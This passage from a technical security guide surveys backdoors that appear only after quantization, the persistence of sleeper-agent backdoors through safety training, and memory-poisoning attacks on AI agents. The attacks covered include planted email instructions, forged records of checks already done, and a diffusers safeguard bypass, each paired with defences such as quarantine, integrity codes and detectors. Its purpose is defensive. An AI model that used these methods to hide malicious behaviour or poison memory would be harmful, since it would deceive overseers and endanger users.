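Some planted behaviour needs no trigger in the input and appears only in a converted copy of the model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* with GGUF, the format for compact models described earlier. Quantization rounds each weight, so many slightly different weights round to the same value. An attacker can therefore adjust the original weights to make the model look clean while the quantized copy keeps the planted behaviour.

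The attacker first trains a model to misbehave. For each weight, they then estimate a range of values that will probably round to the same result. Finally, they train the model to behave well again while keeping every weight inside its range. The full-precision model is now harmless, but when an honest volunteer quantizes it, the rounding largely restores the malicious version.

| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit GGUF |
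|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

In the coding attack, the full-precision model was more secure than the original, which would make it attractive to users. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed after quantization, falling from 65.7% to 64.6%. The same method removed safety training from smaller models. Attempts to get harmful answers from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at full precision and 92% of the time after 4-bit quantization.

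The attacker doesn't need to know which quantized version people will use. In one experiment, a single model targeted nine GGUF types at once, and the share of secure code fell to between 11% and 44%, depending on the type. The coding attack also partly worked with two other quantization methods, but the McDonald's attack hardly did.

Rebuilding the quantized file can't expose such an attack, but an ordinary test can. The quantized model misbehaves all the time, so a few hundred coding tasks would reveal the attack, provided the examiner runs them on the quantized file. The attack relies on people testing only the original model and then deploying a quantized copy.

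Adding small random changes to the weights before quantization can disrupt the attack, because some weights then round to different values. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the original level of code security, but the right amount of noise differed between models. For the Llama model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough, and ten times as much noticeably reduced its abilities. For a smaller Qwen model, the larger amount worked best. An operator would have to find the right amount for each model by experiment, then test the noisy model as a new artifact.

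The examiner should therefore test the exact combination of quantized weights, adapter, tokenizer, chat template and settings that will go into service. If the organisation plans to fine-tune the model, it should repeat the tests afterwards, because fine-tuning can also trigger planted behaviour.

### Repair by further training

Further training may not remove a backdoor that an examiner has found or strongly suspects. In Anthropic's influential 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, as Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise it, the planted behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. A model that has learned to behave well on the developers' test prompts, but still responds to the real trigger, appears safer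 even though the backdoor remains.

Later methods have done better in some tests. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts, so it may reach a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. A more precise method switches off only the internal features that carry the planted behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, this suppressed the language switch, but the researchers had used the known trigger to find the features.

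TrojAI also tested repairs, including further fine-tuning, removing parts of the network and training a new model to imitate the old one. Some reduced the backdoor's success rate while preserving most of the model's normal accuracy. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

Partly removing a backdoor may not be enough. If a repair reduces the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 1%, an attacker who can send 1,000 triggered requests will still succeed about ten times. That might be tolerable if the backdoor makes the model insult the user, but not if it makes the model transfer money.

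Repair is most promising when the examiner knows the trigger, because they can then test whether the repair worked. They should test the exact trigger, partial versions and related wording, since training may suppress the response to the exact trigger but not to the variants. If they don't know the trigger, they can only check the repair by repeating searches that may already have missed the backdoor.

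Replacing a suspect model is often easier than repairing it. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted one, the organisation can fine-tune the trusted model again on data it has checked, which usually costs far less than the original training. If the base model is also suspect, starting again may be too expensive, which makes repair more attractive even though its results are uncertain.

A repaired model is a new artifact, so it has to go through the checks again. The examiner should also keep the unrepaired original and may need it to test a better detector later.

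## Quarantining and checking an agent's memory

An agent whose weights, code and chat template are sound can still do harm because of one false note in its memory. Memory is also harder to quarantine than a model, because an agent can write hundreds of entries a day and may need one minutes later, whereas an organisation may take in a new model only every few months. Memory checks therefore have to be fast and mostly automatic, and they are more error-prone than comparing hashes.

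### How a false entry gets in and why it stays

When a user makes a request, most memory systems search their stored entries and give the model the most relevant ones along with the request. After the session, they turn the record of what happened into new entries, for example by extracting facts or writing a summary. An attacker can plant an entry just by getting some text into that record.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to a certain address as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice. The system keeps the entry outside the conversation, so it outlasts the session. When the agent retrieves it later, nothing shows that a stranger wrote it.

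The text can also arrive through a conversation. Users normally control a chatbot's memory by talking to it, for instance by asking it to remember something, according to *Memory*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An attacker who can get instructions into the conversation can make the same request. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers wrote false entries to ChatGPT's memory this way. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw.

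An agent may store the text long after reading it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical case based on flaws that researchers reported to the company. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. An investigator who reads only the conversation in which the memory changed will not find the document.

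Coding agents have the same problem. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the security non-profit OWASP, describes a flaw that Cisco found in Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer copied a repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. Malicious text then reached the agent's persistent memory and global settings, and influenced its behaviour in other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions that a model treats as most authoritative. This closed the route that Cisco had found, but memory can still mislead an agent from outside the system prompt, where the model gives it less authority.

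### What the attack studies found

Two early attacks summarised by the Coalition for Secure AI, AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025), showed that attackers can poison an agent's memory. AgentPoison planted malicious examples in an agent's memory and optimised a short trigger phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve them. The agents retrieved the examples at least 82% of the time and carried out the attack at least 63% of the time, while their accuracy on other requests fell by no more than 1%.

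The MINJA attack needed no access to the memory store. The attacker asked ordinary-looking questions that led the agent to write the malicious entries itself. Each entry paired a question a victim might ask with a chain of reasoning that ended in the attacker's conclusion. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the original study reported that over 95% of attempts planted an entry and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets, though largely in idealised settings.

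Newer tests follow the false information through every stage. *MemSecBench* (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. On average, 84.2% of the attacks got through the whole writing stage, and in 76.1% the agent later recalled the malicious content. The biggest drop came when the agent had to decide whether to act on that content, which shaped its decisions in 53.7% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. Memory systems thus do little by themselves to stop false entries, and most of the resistance comes from the model's own judgement about whether to act on them.

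Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems by attaching malicious text to a single tool result, then letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Their 155 task sequences covered office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and the longest had 60 sessions. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to each system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

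The malicious text reached later sessions in two ways. Sometimes the original entry stayed in the store and the agent kept retrieving it, which the study calls persistence. In other cases, which the study calls propagation, the agent acted on the entry and then recorded what it had done, creating new entries with the same false content. Deleting the original may therefore not be enough. A memory system may also reword the text or keep only part of it, so a search for the attacker's exact words can miss entries that keep their meaning.

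### Holding new entries

Like a holding area for files, an agent's memory can store an entry but prevent the agent from retrieving it until a person or process approves it. Each entry needs a few extra fields to support this.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | PDF attached to an email from outside | Decides whether the entry starts as held |
| Author | Accounts agent, session 812 | Shows which agent or person wrote it |
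| Time | 2 June, 14:05 | Lets an investigator find everything written during an attack |
| Status | Held | Decides whether a search may return it |
| Integrity code | A short code computed with a secret key | Reveals later changes to the text or the other fields |

A reasonable starting rule is to activate a memory entry immediately if it comes from the user's direct request, and to hold it if it comes from outside material, such as a web page or an email. If an entry has several sources, its status should depend on the least trusted source. Held entries stay in the store as evidence, and the approver can activate them later without asking the agent to reread the source.

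The storage software should set each entry's source and status, and the agent should not be able to change them. Karamchandani and colleagues labelled their forged entries as written by the agent and already verified, and the entries passed a simple check of the source label. Microsoft similarly advises using ordinary software, not instructions to the model, to enforce the boundaries around memory.

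AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against checking only what users type, because text also enters memory through tool results, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which the system merges or summarises older entries. AWS recommends checking text from all four routes for the wrong format or length, for prompt injection and forbidden content, and for content that doesn't fit the current task. The system blocks clearly harmful entries and sends ambiguous ones to a quarantine queue for a person to review, along with a record of the agent, session, time and source.

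Under the AWS scheme, an entry that passes all the checks becomes active even if it came from a stranger. A false bank account number would probably pass, because it has the right format, contains no suspicious instruction and fits the task of paying a supplier. Holding entries based on their source would stop it, but would make the queue much longer.

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, a free program, can enforce either rule. It sits between the agent and its store and screens every read and write. The operator writes a policy that sets which entries to allow, redact, quarantine or block. The example policy on the project's page allows everything by default and quarantines only entries of unusual size, so an operator who wants to hold material from outside sources has to write a stricter one.

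Separating memory stores limits the damage when a false entry gets through. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends giving each user, session or agent its own section of memory, and allowing a shared section only when someone has decided it is necessary and chosen which agents may use it.

### What an integrity code can detect

Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so an intruder who edits an entry could replace its hash too. A keyed integrity code, usually an HMAC, prevents this by combining the text with a secret key. The storage software computes the code when it writes an entry and again whenever it reads the entry. If the two codes differ, someone has altered the entry without the key. AWS suggests keeping the key in a separate key-management service.

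The code should cover every field in an entry, not only the text. Otherwise an intruder could change "held" to "active" and leave the code valid. Even a code that covers every field can't show that an entry is missing or that someone has restored an older version with its own valid code. Detecting these changes requires a log that accepts new records but no edits. Amazon's agent memory service keeps such a history and marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them.

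A false entry has a valid code if the agent wrote it in the normal way and nobody has altered it since. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested the hardest version of this problem, in which an attacker plants misleading material in sources that the agent will read, and the agent itself writes the harmful entry when it summarises them.

One system signs each memory entry and records which earlier entries influenced it. If an entry derives from outside material, the agent may still use it to answer questions, but the system blocks any sensitive action, such as a payment, that relies on it. In a simulation of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one kind, and adding the record of influences stopped all three.

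They also tried six banking tasks with a real model and a setup they had deliberately made vulnerable. All six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with the full system. This is good evidence that the extra record matters, but the test was small. In a more ordinary setup, only one of the six attacks succeeded even with no defence.

### Making the search respect the status

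Marking a memory entry as held or invalid has no effect unless the search checks for the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this with five widely used memory systems. They gave each system an outdated policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbade this. They then asked each system an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

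None of the systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid. One recorded this status but didn't show it to the application. Graphiti showed the status but still returned the old policy, as did mem0 when the researchers changed one setting. These two systems ranked the old policy above its replacement in every scenario, and agents chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of the entries, so they couldn't tell which policy was current.

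The same thing could easily happen to held entries. An operator can test for this by storing a harmless made-up fact, marking it as held and asking the agent about it. Shen and colleagues also built a guard that sits between the agent and the store and withholds entries it can identify as revoked or conflicting with their replacements. The guard misses a revoked entry if the store never recorded the revocation and the entry doesn't clearly contradict its replacement.

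### The Coalition for Secure AI's playbooks

The incident response framework described earlier includes three playbooks for poisoned memory and documents. The one for MINJA has the following steps:

1. Monitor new entries for changes in meaning, duplicates, and reasoning that leads from a harmless question to a harmful conclusion.
2. If an entry looks suspicious, suspend access to that part of the memory and keep the session away from users.
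3. Send the analysts a snapshot of the memory, the logs and the questions that may have planted the entry.
4. Compare the entry with earlier, sound chains of reasoning to confirm that it is malicious.
5. Delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack affected how it plans.
6. Record the incident so that others can audit it and improve detection.

The AgentPoison playbook also includes monitoring which entries each request retrieves, because a planted entry may look harmless until a request containing a trigger phrase retrieves it. Responders isolate the entries linked to the suspected trigger, and a person reads them before anyone purges them. The team then updates the search index.

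The third playbook covers false tags on documents that an AI system searches, such as a popular label on an unrelated product. Responders temporarily remove the item from the search index but leave the document in place. After a person has removed, corrected or approved the tags, the team rebuilds the index. This comes closest to a true quarantine, and it would work equally well for memory entries.

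All three playbooks start when something looks suspicious, so they depend on detectors. They also have no step for finding what the agent has derived from a bad entry, though Yang and colleagues' results show that this step is necessary. In the MINJA playbook, relabelling is better than deletion because it keeps the evidence and responders can undo it.

### How well simple rules work

Memory Guard uses fixed rules, such as searching for phrases typical of prompt injection and for text that looks like a password or access key. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own benchmark and flagged none of 15 harmless entries. A typical check took 59 millionths of a second.

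Two of the three misses were access keys that were one and three characters longer than the rule expected. The third was an oversized entry just below the size limit. Because the program is open source, an attacker can read the rules and could disguise a key by encoding it. The test included only 15 harmless entries, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 18%.

Instructing an assistant to reject attempts to write to its memory protects some models much more than others. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used an automatic method to improve these instructions. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 then almost never planted an entry, but the same defences were unreliable for other models and against attackers who adapted to them.

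Checking entries one at a time can also miss those that are harmful only in combination. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences that check entries as they are written mainly stop those that are harmful by themselves. Suppose one entry gives a supplier's new account number and another says that payments to existing suppliers don't need to be confirmed by phone. Each looks routine, but an agent that retrieves both may pay a thief without checking. The study found that no single type of defence worked against every kind of harmful entry.

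### A detector with a bound on false alarms

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines the entries returned by a search as a group rather than one by one. Its detector looks for several false entries that an attacker planted together.

The first stage ignores the text of the entries and checks only whether they have the same author, were written at nearly the same time, and come from the same session. In one example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The search returns four entries. Three of them answer "yes", and the same author wrote all three within four seconds in one session, so half of the six possible pairs are close in time. The fourth is a genuine definition from two years earlier. The group scores 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the detector flags it.

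If the first stage finds nothing, a language model reads each entry and estimates the probability that it is malicious. The group's score is the highest of these. To choose a threshold, the operator first scores N groups that are known to be clean. The chance that the second stage wrongly flags a new clean group is then at most

α + 1/(N + 1),

where α is the false alarm rate the operator is aiming for. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, this is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%.

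The extra term comes from the small number of clean examples. If the new group is of the same kind as the 30 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking. The operator can therefore adjust the false alarm rate only in steps of 1/31, or about 3.2%. Five per cent lies between one step and two, and the bound adds one step to it. With 200 clean groups, the bound would fall to about 5.5%.

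The full detector wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean groups in the tests, which is above the bound. This is consistent with the mathematics because the bound covers only the second stage, and about 5% of clean groups exceed the first stage's separate threshold. The bound is also an average over possible sets of clean examples, so an operator's particular set can produce a higher rate. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 test settings, but each setting had only 30 clean groups, so a single false alarm changed its measured rate by 3.3 percentage points.

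At the measured rate, the check would wrongly flag nearly ten groups of entries daily for an agent that searches its memory 100 times a day. Honest work can look coordinated. For example, a user who dictates several notes about one project in an afternoon creates entries with the same author, time and session. If the agent later moves to a different kind of work, its entries may no longer resemble the clean examples, and then the bound doesn't apply.

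In return, the detector caught 99% of coordinated attacks, compared with 38% for the language model alone. When attackers hid all three signs, the detector's catch rate fell to 47%. It cannot catch a single false entry, such as one false bank account number from one email, because it has nothing to compare the entry with.

### Forged memories of past checks

Karamchandani and colleagues designed an attack on the notes an agent keeps about its own earlier decisions. The forged notes record that a check has already been done, rather than telling the agent to skip it. For example, a note might record that another system has validated a batch of patient data. Later forged notes then cite the earlier ones as precedent. After enough repetition, the forgeries outnumber the real notes, so detectors that look for unusual entries miss them.

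The attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models against an agent that imports medical records. Neither a keyword filter nor A-MemGuard, a defence that compares entries with one another, made any difference. The attack was less effective when the agent had other evidence available. It succeeded in 52% of trials with an agent that answers questions from retrieved passages and in 48% with a shopping agent.

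The SENTINEL defence has five layers, but only the last one mattered against this attack. It scores each note from 0 to 1 on five signs of forgery, including claims of more past runs than the store could hold, implausibly perfect records and stock phrases. It rejects a note if the average score is above 0.5, which requires at least three signs. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent. With 50 trials per setting, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

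SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine notes, which means, with 95% confidence, that its true false alarm rate is below about 3/326, or 0.9%. An agent that writes 1,000 such notes a day could still lose up to nine genuine ones daily. This limit assumes that the agent's notes resemble the test notes. The researchers wrote 26 of those by hand and collected the other 300 from the same three simulated agents, so an agent that does different work could have a higher rate.

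The success against the attack is even less certain to carry over, because the researchers took some of the signs from the attack's own templates. When they reworded the forged notes to avoid those signs, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. An operator can use it to stop copies of a known attack, but shouldn't activate an important entry just because SENTINEL has passed it.

A better defence against this attack is to keep proof of completed checks outside the agent's memory. If the program that validates patient data writes its result to a log that the agent can't edit, the import program can check the log instead of relying on the agent's memory.

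### Repairing a memory after one false entry

Suppose an accounts agent reads an emailed PDF on 2 June and stores a false bank account number for a supplier. On 5 June it writes a weekly summary based on this entry and nine genuine ones. On 12 June it writes an overview of suppliers based on the weekly summary and 14 other genuine entries, and copies the overview to a store it shares with a purchasing agent. On 16 June a clerk phones the supplier and learns that the number is false.

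Four records now contain the false number: the original entry, the weekly summary, the overview and the shared copy. If every record lists the records it was based on, the operator can work forwards from the original entry to find the others. A search for records based on the original entry finds the weekly summary, a search for records based on the summary finds the overview, and so on. The operator holds each record as soon as it is found. The operator also needs to block the email, or the agent may read it again and store the same number.

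The operator should then search both stores for the account number itself, in case the agent copied it without recording where it came from. The operator should also list every session that retrieved any of the four records, since repairing the memory won't recover a payment already sent. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* describes a more automatic process for advanced users, in which one alert quarantines the affected entries in every agent that received them.

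The alternative is to restore a snapshot, a complete copy of the memory from an earlier date. Suppose the last clean snapshots of both stores are from 1 June. Since then, the agent's own store has gained 180 entries, three of which contain the false number, and the shared store has gained 60, one of which contains it.

| Method | Records with the false number removed | Genuine records lost |
|---|---|---|
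| Delete only the original entry | 1 of 4 | None |
| Remove all four and rebuild the summaries | 4 of 4, if the trace is complete | None, if the entries behind the summaries still exist |
| Restore the agent's own store | 3 of 4 | 177 |
| Restore both stores | 4 of 4 | 236 |

If the operator restores only the agent's own store, the agent can pick up the false number again from the shared copy. Restoring both is thorough but discards two weeks of work by both agents to remove four records, so selective removal is clearly better here. The case for selective removal is weaker if the records of parents are missing or an intruder could write directly to the store, because the operator then can't know how many false entries there are. Even then, the operator can keep the current memory in quarantine, restore the snapshot, and add the later entries back as someone checks them.

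Tracing depends on how accurately the system identifies which entries influenced a new one. Ouyang and Hou give each link a weight and ignore links below a threshold. In one of their tests, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker than the one before. The three links in the example would then have weights of 0.9, 0.63 and 0.44, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the shared copy. During an incident, it is safer to set the threshold low, quarantine too many records and release the sound ones afterwards.

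Deleting a summary can also destroy genuine facts, because some memory systems delete the original entries after merging them. The weekly summary might be the only remaining record of nine such facts. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery on a store with 30 poisoned entries of five kinds. In one kind, an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source contained a false instruction. Automatic methods that did not destroy these entries removed none of the false instructions. The recovery tool quarantines the entries so that a person can separate the true part from the false.

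The test scored each method on how much poison it removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back. Doing nothing and erasing everything both scored zero. A method that permanently removed all the poison but lost half of the useful memory would score about 0.67. The best of the seven methods, which deleted everything from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. It worked only because each entry's source was recorded, which is a strong reason to start recording sources before an attack happens.

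*MemSecBench* likewise found that, in selective repair, keeping genuine memories intact is harder than removing false ones. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gentler method that uses weak prompts to expose poisoned memories and then makes the agent forget only those. The paper reports a good balance between security and usefulness. In a quarantine, the prompts might help the operator find suspect entries to hold instead of erase.

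After a repair, someone should check that the false information is gone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that traces can remain in summaries, search indexes and copies. It describes tests that compare an agent whose false memory has been deleted with one that never had it. In the example, the operator could ask both agents for the supplier's account number in a new session. If only the repaired agent gives the false number, a copy has survived.

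### Whether holds make an agent forget too much

Holding everything from outside delays the entries that make an agent's memory useful, since its main value is in saving what the agent has read. If an agent writes 300 entries a day from emails and web pages, and a person needs a minute to review each one, the review takes five hours a day. Most organisations would soon stop reviewing the entries carefully or turn the hold off.

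Storing less may not make an agent much less useful, though. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compared existing memory systems and found that storing more increased the risk without reliably making the agent more useful. Mem0 kept a much smaller share of its source material than LangMem, yet scored 53.3% on ordinary tasks, against LangMem's 52.8%. Retrieving more entries for each request did improve performance, but it also helped attacks. A hold that keeps many relevant entries out of the search will therefore reduce performance to some extent.

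A hold also doesn't affect the current session. The agent can still use a document while reading it, and can reread it later if it knows where to look, so it mostly loses time. The loss is more serious for knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as a customer's explanation in a chat.

An operator can reduce the loss by deciding what an entry may be used for, instead of either trusting it fully or hiding it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that whether a memory needs verification depends on the action and how serious a mistake would be, so nobody can tell from the memory alone. A remembered delivery address may be good enough for drafting a letter but not for shipping expensive equipment. Ouyang and Hou's system applies the same principle by letting an agent mention an entry from outside but not make a payment because of it.

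This suggests a third status between held and active. An agent could use an entry with no warning signs to answer questions, citing its source, but any payment, deletion or message to outsiders based on it would require confirmation from another source. People would then have to check only the few entries that an agent wants to act on. The accounts agent could remember and mention the supplier's new bank details, but a clerk would confirm them by phone before the first payment.

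The compromise leaves some risk because a false entry can still distort advice or a summary that the user may act on, even if it triggers no sensitive action. Entries that contain instructions, or that someone has reported as false, should therefore stay fully hidden.

Holding a genuine correction can also do harm. If an entry containing a new rule that requires two reviewers for each software release is waiting in the queue, the agent will keep following the old rule, as many of the agents did in Shen and colleagues' tests. When a held entry contradicts an active one, the system should alert a person at once and have the agent ask before acting on either.

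## Checking again when a model is loaded and while it runs

Checking a file shows only what it contained at that moment. Before a program loads the model, someone may change the file, the loader that reads it, or other software the loader depends on. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The gap can last for months if a released model sits on a server's disk, but a fraction of a second can be enough for an attack.

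### A safety check that came too early

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio, and people download it about seven million times a month. Some of these models need their own Python code, which the library is supposed to run only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how a malicious repository could get around this restriction.

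The library loaded a model in two steps. A download function read the configuration, stopped if it found custom code that the user hadn't allowed, and otherwise saved the files to disk. The loader then read the configuration again from disk, separately determined which code the model needed, and ran it without repeating the check. Custom code that only the loader found therefore ran without the user's permission.

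Zaban and Shani found two ways this could happen. The check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader could run a file that the check had missed. The download function also fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, each of which got the newest version of the repository. If the publisher changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between those requests, the check covered one version and the loader ran another. An attacker could hardly time this change to catch a chosen victim, but some users of a popular model would happen to be downloading it at that moment.

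OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes three more variants. Two of them affected people who loaded a model from a folder on their own computer, which skipped the download function and the check inside it. This is a problem for anyone who uses a holding area, because loading a stored copy is otherwise safer.

Hugging Face fixed all five flaws in version 0.38.0, released around 1 May 2026. It moved the check into the one function that loads all custom code, wherever the code comes from.

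That fix was right, but more followed. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change in version 0.41.0, from 6 October, that makes the library select one exact version of a repository when loading starts. Three weeks later, version 0.42.1 fixed another way around the safeguard, in how the library interprets the names of a model's components. A load-time check still has to recognise everything that can run code.

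Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in Transformers, the library for text models. After a user reviews and allows a model's custom code, the library in some cases fetches a newer version. It prints a warning but runs the new version anyway.

Pinning an exact version protects against a swap between two requests. It wouldn't have helped with the overlooked file, which could already have been in the pinned version. An examiner who listed every Python file in the repository would have found it, and OSV recommends looking for unexpected Python files if an immediate upgrade isn't possible.

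### Hashing the bytes that the program will use

Hash checks can have the same weakness. Suppose a start-up script checks that the weights in a folder match their expected hash, then starts a program that opens the folder again. An intruder who can write to the folder can replace the weights after the check but before the program reads them.

The operator can make the folder read-only before the check and keep it that way until loading has finished. Or the program can read each file once, hash it as it arrives in memory, and refuse to answer requests until the final hash matches. The second method is safe only for weights-only formats, because a malicious pickle file could run its code before the program finishes computing the hash.

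### What a recheck costs

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured how long a small Python tool takes to verify a model file before opening it. A 10 MiB file (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes) took 0.032 seconds and a 1,024 MiB (1 GiB) file took 3.334 seconds, which is about 310 MiB per second in both cases.

The 140 GB model in the earlier copying example is about 133,500 MiB. At the speed Dhekne measured for the largest file, hashing it would take 435 seconds, a little over seven minutes and almost four times as long as copying it. It could take longer in practice, because Dhekne's test files were already in the computer's working memory and a slow disk would add time.

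A seven-minute delay hardly matters for a model that an operator loads once a week, but it matters a lot for a service that starts extra copies when traffic rises, since the new copies might not be ready until the rush is over. Large models usually consist of many files, so operators can shorten the delay by hashing several at once. Eight processor cores, each working at the same speed, would finish in under a minute, provided the storage could deliver about 2.6 GB per second.

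In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue for checking a model before every use if possible, not just once when it is saved to disk. They cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. An insider like that may have legitimate access to the folder where released models are stored, and so could change a model after it passes its first check.

### Hashing on the graphics card

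An ordinary hash function mixes each block of a file with the result so far, so it has to process the blocks in order. Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, uses a tree of hashes instead, which suits a graphics card because the card can run thousands of small calculations at once.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number, and repeats this until one hash is left. A 140 GB model would have about 17 million blocks and need 25 rounds of pairing. If someone changes one weight, the hash of its block changes, and so does every hash computed from it, including the last.

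Hashing on a graphics card was up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi measured this speed-up on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using the SHA3 hash function. With the widely used SHA-256, the speed-up on the same card was only 1.1 to 30 times, depending on the model and method, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. It reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre card.

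An operator who needs SHA-256 should therefore plan for the smaller gains. At 30 times Dhekne's speed, hashing the 140 GB model would take about 15 seconds. This estimate is rough at best, because the two studies used different computers and Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL.

The fastest version of Sentry needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB. A slower version also records a hash for each layer, which would help an investigator find where a model had changed or confirm that fine-tuning had altered only the intended layers.

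Sentry hashes the weights after they have reached the card's memory, so nobody can swap them between the check and the load. It produces a tree hash, which differs from the file's ordinary hash, so the publisher or the holding area has to compute the tree hash in advance and sign it. If the serving program converts the weights to another precision as it loads them, the signed hash must be of the converted weights.

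Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker who can tamper with a model anywhere before it reaches the card: on the hub, during the download or on the user's own disk. They also assume the computers that sign and verify models are secure. An intruder who controlled the verifying computer could make it report a match every time. Sentry covers weights and datasets, so the operator still has to hash the tokenizer, chat template, configuration and loader code in the usual way. These files are small, so hashing them normally takes well under a second.

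### Recording the software around the model

The same model file can be harmless with one version of diffusers and dangerous with an earlier one. Its hash is the same in both cases, so the operator also needs a record of the software version.

When Modelstamp saves a model, it writes a small file next to it with the model's hash, the Python version, the platform and the versions of certain installed packages. Before loading the model, it compares these details with what is now on the computer. If the hash doesn't match, the model doesn't load. If a package version differs, Modelstamp only gives a warning by default, but the operator can set it to block loading instead.

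Modelstamp reports changes only in packages that the model is likely to use, so that users don't learn to ignore its warnings. In one test, Dhekne changed six unrelated packages and Modelstamp reported nothing. In another, the same six changed along with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that the model needed, and Modelstamp reported only scikit-learn. It behaved as designed in all 14 tests, but the tests don't measure how many real problems it would catch.

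Modelstamp tracks nine packages, mostly for traditional statistical models. It doesn't track PyTorch, Transformers or graphics drivers, so an operator who runs language models would have to apply the same method themselves, recording the versions of the loader library, PyTorch, the serving program and the driver.

A version that matches the record can still be vulnerable. If the operator made the record when diffusers 0.37.1 was current, that vulnerable version matches and the repaired one triggers a warning. So the operator has to renew the record with every approved update and keep a separate list of versions with known flaws. Checking version numbers also won't detect an intruder's edits to an installed package if its number stays the same. Hashing the whole container image would expose such edits.

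### Weights that change in memory

A model in service may stay in a graphics card's memory for weeks, and an attacker can alter it there without changing the file. One method, called Rowhammer, exploits the close spacing of rows of memory cells, each of which stores a bit as an electric charge. If a program reads the same row repeatedly, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, even if the program has no permission to write there.

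Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, using an attack called *GPUHammer*. They flipped up to eight bits on an A6000 card, and a single flip reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format for storing weights, five of the bits set the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Attackers can also use bit flips to plant backdoors, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

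NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data so the card can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This stopped GPUHammer but could slow models by up to 10%.

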